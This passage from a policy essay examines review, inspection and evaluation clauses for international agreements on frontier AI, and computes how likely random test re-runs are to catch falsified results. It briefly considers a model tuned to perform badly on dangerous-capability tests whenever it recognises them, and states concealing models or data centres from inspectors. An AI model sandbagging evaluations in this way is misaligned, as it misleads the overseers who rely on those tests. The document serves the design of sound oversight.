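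Testing a frontier model can itself cause harm, a problem that inspectors in older regimes hardly ever face. A nuclear inspector who wipes a wall for traces of uranium cannot set off a reaction. But an evaluator testing whether a model can attack a computer network has to let it attack something, and a mistake in the settings can lead it to attack a real network instead of a simulated one. An agency that tested frontier models would need secure facilities, someone with the authority to stop a test, and probably insurance.

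The incident also reduced oversight, because Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations. The halt may have prevented further harm, but outsiders learned less about Anthropic's models while it lasted. Under an agreement that required such evaluations, a state or company could use a real accident to justify keeping evaluators out for much longer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, which a test shortly before release would come too late to do. They could also read records that a company would not send off-site.

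The closest arms control precedent for Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators is the American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory. A treaty gave those inspectors the right to stay, and they reported to their own government, whereas the evaluators have only the companies' promises. The evaluators will also depend on the company staff they work beside for information and goodwill, so it is important that someone other than the company pays them and decides when they leave. If an evaluator could report a dangerous result only to the company's board, every government, including the company's own, would be as uninformed as before.

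## Designing the clauses for a frontier AI agreement

Several researchers have drafted agreements on frontier AI, with very different clauses on review and monitoring. Experience with older agreements supports some of these clauses much better than others, though nearly all of it applies to AI only by analogy.

### What the proposals would set up

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because they fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would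 oversee a new technical agency.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty. Companies could train models above a compute threshold unless public evaluators, mainly national AI safety institutes, found the risk unacceptable. In that case, the state responsible for the company would have to make sure development paused.

Leklem and Maheshwari want a new inspectorate organised like the OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons. The inspectorate would rely mostly on continuous data about power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. Finke is more concerned with how a limit on compute should end. He suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit.

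| Proposal | Scheduled review | Who checks | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | After three years, then every three years | New agency, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Council decides by consensus; states may act alone as a last resort |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed date; institutes revise the threshold | Network of AI safety institutes | The state pauses development |
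| Leklem and Maheshwari | No fixed date; continuous revision of inspection methods | New inspectorate | Inspection of the anomaly |
| Finke | Decision after five years, with a possible two-year extension | New organisation for the relaxation conditions | Mainly loss of reputation |

None of these proposals has an early joint review.

### When to meet and how often

The argument for holding the first review within months rests on the managerial view of compliance and a few case histories, such as the naval agreement and New START. The strongest statistical evidence is about what reviewers examine. Reviews of bribery laws had no discernible effect on companies until reviewers began examining actual cases, so the first meeting on AI should examine some real evaluations as well as each state's rules.

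Scher and colleagues adapted their review clause from the NPT and shortened the interval from five years to three because AI changes quickly. They add that the interval "may need to be further shortened". *Article XIV*, a version of the draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets a three-year interval. But its amendments need every party's acceptance, so one state could block any change to the text.

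Three years looks much too long. Leklem and Maheshwari say AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. The table shows what both figures imply if the trends continue.

| Time between reviews | Cycles of new capabilities | Compute needed for the same capability at the end |
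|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 to 1 | 58% |
| 1 year | 0.5 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 years | 1.5 to 6 | 4% |
| 5 years | 2.5 to 10 | 0.4% |

After three years, a developer who stayed just under the limit could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the limit was set. The draft tries to slow this by restricting research, and the head of the agency could tighten the limit immediately. But that change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so either the United States or China could block a lasting change.

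Recent events suggest the fast end of the range is realistic. In mid-2026, the US government moved to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to the Asia Society think-tank briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By early September, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra. With a yearly review, the parties might discuss a model only after companies had replaced it, so six months seems the longest sensible interval for now. This is a judgement from the pace of change, since nobody has compared reviews at different intervals.

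Governments do not need to meet to adjust a technical threshold. In one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues survey, the parties review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva. In another, two researchers suggest revising it as often as "every couple of months". Specialists could make these revisions between the six-monthly reviews, which could then focus on whether each state had kept its promises.

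Finke rates a fixed time limit highly because everyone can tell when it has expired and because many treaties have one. He rates it low for accuracy, since the date doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limit to expire can also use the last years to prepare for a race. The parties should therefore keep any decision on renewal out of the six-monthly compliance reviews.

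The notice period for withdrawal also affects when reviews should be held. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke suggests only four months, so that parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The fastest builders have needed about that long to build a frontier data centre. With four months' notice, a state could announce its departure just after one six-monthly review and leave before the next. The parties should therefore bring the next review forward when a state gives notice.

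### Automatic checks or checks on request

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for a challenge inspection, and each party can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council has to approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it gives the suspected state no such veto.

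Leklem and Maheshwari propose that certain anomalies in computing automatically trigger an inspection, so that no party has to make an accusation. The record of unused challenge inspections supports this by showing that the old method fails, but it doesn't show that automatic triggers would work. One trigger might be an unexplained jump in a data centre's power use, but operators would soon learn how large a jump led to an inspection and could stay slightly below it. The many readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat illustrate this risk with fixed thresholds.

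A quota of random checks is harder to evade because a state cannot avoid them by changing its conduct. It also spares governments from having to accuse each other. Experimental support comes from Gujarat, where a package that included random re-checks made auditors more truthful, though the experiment did not test the re-checks separately. Parties would still need a right to request inspections when sudden suspicions arise, and that right would work better if the state under suspicion had no vote.

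### Two governments or an institution

Bilateral checks would need the agreement of only two states, the United States and China, whose companies matter most. Each would rely on its own experts instead of waiting for a new organisation to hire staff. The parties to bilateral arms control treaties already inspect each other under nearly all of the treaties' mechanisms. Scher and colleagues accept part of the argument for bilateral checks. Their draft creates an agency, but it requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored training run in writing, and both countries keep their own verification programmes.

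Some Chinese specialists also favour a modest start. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter issue by aisafetychina, summarises their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, agreed terminology, and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US".

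Cai's objection has some force against any plan that adopts American tests. According to Asia Society, assessments of Chinese models by the main American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are sometimes politicised. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that CAISI would grade their companies fairly. The two sides would have to choose the tests together, and each would need the same right to re-run the other's tests.

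The United States has different reasons to hesitate. Some American policymakers see even a voluntary review as a first step toward a licensing system that would slow their companies in the competition with China. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A procedure that delayed American releases by two months but barely delayed Chinese ones would use up more than a quarter of that lead. American officials also worry about Chinese theft of technology, so they may resist giving Chinese inspectors access to American companies' models.

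Bilateral inspection is also weak because it depends on relations between the two governments, as the end of inspections under New START showed, and because other countries must rely on the two powers' accounts of what happened. Cai argues that AI governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries. An institution could give those countries a source of information that neither power controlled.

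An institution might also make it easier to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

Scher and colleagues would require their agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. This largely gives up an advantage often claimed for institutions, that they can confirm compliance without passing on everything they see. The clause would reassure the two governments that the agency was hiding nothing, but a Chinese company that showed the agency its training code would have to assume that American intelligence would receive whatever the agency recorded. If Coe and Vaynman are right about why states refuse inspection, the clause would make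 refusals more likely.

The network of safety institutes relies on cooperation between national bodies. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The others would then have to recognise its results. Between two rival states, this comes close to self-reporting, because each government would test its own companies and tell the other the results. The United States and China also lack an obvious body for the job. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries: CAISI can evaluate models but cannot control their release, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks.

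At the start, the best option is probably for each state's evaluators to test models at home and for a joint team to re-run some of the tests. The team could include one evaluator from a third country that both sides accept, perhaps Singapore, which has its own institute. As other states joined, a permanent institution could take over. Scher and colleagues imagine a similar sequence, from exchanging information, through testing verification methods, to a full agency. This proposal is a judgement about what the two governments might accept. It has some historical support, since institutions do most of their inspecting under multilateral treaties, but no study shows that one kind of inspector produces better compliance than the other.

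### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

The experimental evidence is strongest on how auditors are appointed and paid. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully when the plants they audited neither chose nor paid them. An AI company should therefore not select its evaluator or negotiate the fee, and a government should not be able to choose which foreign evaluators examine its companies. A common fund could pay evaluators a fixed rate, and the joint team could assign them at random from a list both sides had approved.

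Giving the choice to governments does not by itself make evaluators independent. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out a new head of CAISI in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had previously worked for Anthropic. Scher and colleagues would give the head of their proposed agency more protection. The head would be appointed for four years, and neither power could end the appointment alone because the Council decides by consensus. But the Council also adopts the budget, so either power could threaten to block the agency's funding. Fixing contributions several years ahead would reduce that risk.

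Good evaluators are also expensive. Leklem and Maheshwari report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which the two governments can afford. The harder problem is that the inspectors' most likely future employers would be the companies they inspect. Barring inspectors from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would make recruitment harder. The OPCW loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years, and an AI inspectorate should not copy that rule.

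### What to publish

The evidence for publication is moderate and comes from other fields, mainly the factory inspections in Cambodia. The Soviet Union's private admission about its missile launchers is evidence against it.

US practice is moving towards secrecy. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. There are good reasons to keep the contents of such tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers what to try and help companies train their models for the tests.

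The parties could still publish less sensitive facts, such as how many models each state had declared, how many tests the joint team had repeated, and how many discrepancies remained unexplained. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter, at least about detailed evaluation results, which the head of the agency may release if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An ordinary case of a company skipping a test would probably not qualify, although public embarrassment might be most useful in such a case.

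### What follows an adverse finding

The large meta-analysis of treaties gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to attach a consequence to a bad result.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council may demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Other states could still respond on their own, first with measures such as sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. A small breach by one of the two main parties might therefore go unpunished or provoke a dangerous response.

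A milder penalty that takes effect by default would fill this gap. For example, a company might have to suspend a model whose test result the joint team could not reproduce, and the suspension would last until both states agreed to lift it. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked the same way but did not bring the inspectors back, so the penalty should be small enough that a state would rather correct the problem than leave the agreement.

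An automatic suspension could also tempt each state to delay its rival's releases by disputing the results. A one-month pause would erase a seventh of American companies' estimated lead. The suspension should therefore begin only after a second re-run has failed and the evaluator from the third country agrees that the discrepancy is real. This arrangement is based on analogy and judgement, because no AI agreement has yet penalised a state.

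### An example: two states promise to test before deployment

Suppose two states promise that their companies will not deploy a model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute until a public evaluator has tested it. The evaluator would test whether the model can help with biological weapons, help with nuclear weapons, hack, or evade human control. "Deploy" includes large-scale use inside the company. The American order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so the two states might allow evaluators the same period.

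The states should decide in advance which results would be serious enough to stop a release. A model's ability to answer biology exam questions is a poor criterion because, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, a model that can answer them may be little help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. A trial of whether novices do better at realistic laboratory tasks with the model than without it would be more convincing but much slower.

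| Time after entry into force | Step | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The duty to test begins | Analogy with North Korea, which used a long delay before inspections to separate plutonium |
| Day 30 | Each state declares its models, their fingerprints and their test results | Long use of declarations in arms control; the date is a judgement |
| Days 60 to 90 | A joint team re-runs one test in each state as a trial | Judgement |
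| Month 6 | First joint review | Theory, and analogy with the naval agreement and New START |
| Every 6 months | Random re-runs, then a joint review | Experiment in Gujarat for the re-runs; pace of AI for the interval |
| Within 30 days of a trigger | Extra review | Judgement |
| Year 3 | Decision on whether to create a permanent institution | Judgement |

States may miss a deadline for declarations. Under the Paris Agreement, new reports on emission targets were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. With only two parties, a missing declaration would be obvious, and the first review should then be held earlier.

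The trial inspection would test the procedure without reaching a verdict on either state. The team would learn whether its computers worked, how long a re-run took, and how much two honest runs of the same test could differ. The trial should start with biological or nuclear dangers. Asia Society considers these among the easiest subjects for technical exchange because neither government wants such knowledge to spread, whereas American complaints about Chinese cyber operations complicate any exchange on hacking. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in classified conditions since April 2024, so there is some experience to draw on.

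After the first review, the parties would meet every six months and also when one of the following happened:

- A model crossed an agreed danger threshold in a test.
- A company planned to use more than three times as much compute as for any model declared before.
- A serious incident affected the other state.
- A discrepancy remained unexplained after the second re-run.
- A state gave notice of withdrawal.

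Triggers based on capability follow the technology more closely than dates do, but the first trigger depends on honest testing. A state that falsified a test result could prevent the review that the true result would have triggered, so the agreement also needs the fixed dates as a backstop. If AI progress slowed, the parties could lengthen the interval between meetings to a year, but they should do so only by agreement, so that neither could cancel a meeting by claiming that nothing had changed.

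### How many tests to repeat

Suppose one state has declared ten models since the last review. With four tests for each model, it has 40 results to report, and it has falsified four of them. The joint team picks ten at random and repeats them. If a re-run always exposes a falsified result, the team fails only when all four are among the 30 it leaves alone. The chance of this is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30.

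The team therefore has a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one of the four. With 20 re-runs, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

Real re-runs would be less reliable. A company might have tuned the model to do badly on the dangerous task whenever it recognised the test. The joint team would then get the same reassuring score as the dishonest evaluator. The table shows the chance of catching at least one of the four falsified results, depending on how likely each re-run is to expose the falsification.

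| Results re-run | Always exposes it | 80% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 20 of 40 | 95% | 88% | 69% |
| All 40 | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

If a re-run exposes falsification only half the time, the team has to repeat every test to do about as well as it would with 20 perfect re-runs. The calculation also assumes that the re-runs fail independently. If the company used the same trick in all four cases, repeating more tests may add very little, and the team would do better to vary the test.

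In the earlier game, a yearly check needed a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating to deter it. Even the weakest combination in the table has a 42 per cent chance, and these checks would take place twice a year. But the threshold of one in three assumed that the other state would certainly respond. If it responded only half the time, the chance of punishment at each review would be 21 per cent. Twenty re-runs per review would then be better than ten, and would mean three or four a month, which seems manageable for a small permanent team.

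Honest states would also face false alarms, because small differences in method can change a result. If re-runs appeared to contradict 5 per cent of honest results, an honest state would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten re-runs and a 64 per cent chance in twenty. The trial inspection's measurements of how much honest results vary would help the team tell false alarms from falsification.

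A state gains most by falsifying results for its most capable models, so the team could always repeat the tests on the newest one and choose the rest at random. It should still choose a substantial share at random, or the state would know which results it could safely falsify.

Re-runs cannot detect a model that a state has not declared. If the state leaves its dangerous models off the list, the listed results may all be genuine, and the team could repeat every one without finding anything wrong. Better sampling could even encourage states to hide models. Suppose other methods, such as satellites, power data and whistleblowers, have a 40 per cent chance of exposing the hidden models. Once re-runs have more than a 40 per cent chance of exposing falsified results, a state determined to cheat will hide models instead, and further re-runs will add little deterrence.

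The joint team should therefore spend some of its effort checking that the list is complete. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to look for unauthorised training and data centres, and gives examples of how a state might evade them. The state could put a data centre underground or inside a power plant, buy chips through shell companies, or use older chips that attract less attention. Since these tricks evade different methods, a state would have to use several at once.

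The agreement could also make concealment itself a breach, as several treaties between Washington and Moscow did. Leklem and Maheshwari found seven such prohibitions in their data, all in bilateral treaties, and Scher and colleagues include one in their draft. A state that found a disguised data centre could then raise it at the next review without first proving what its chips had been used for.
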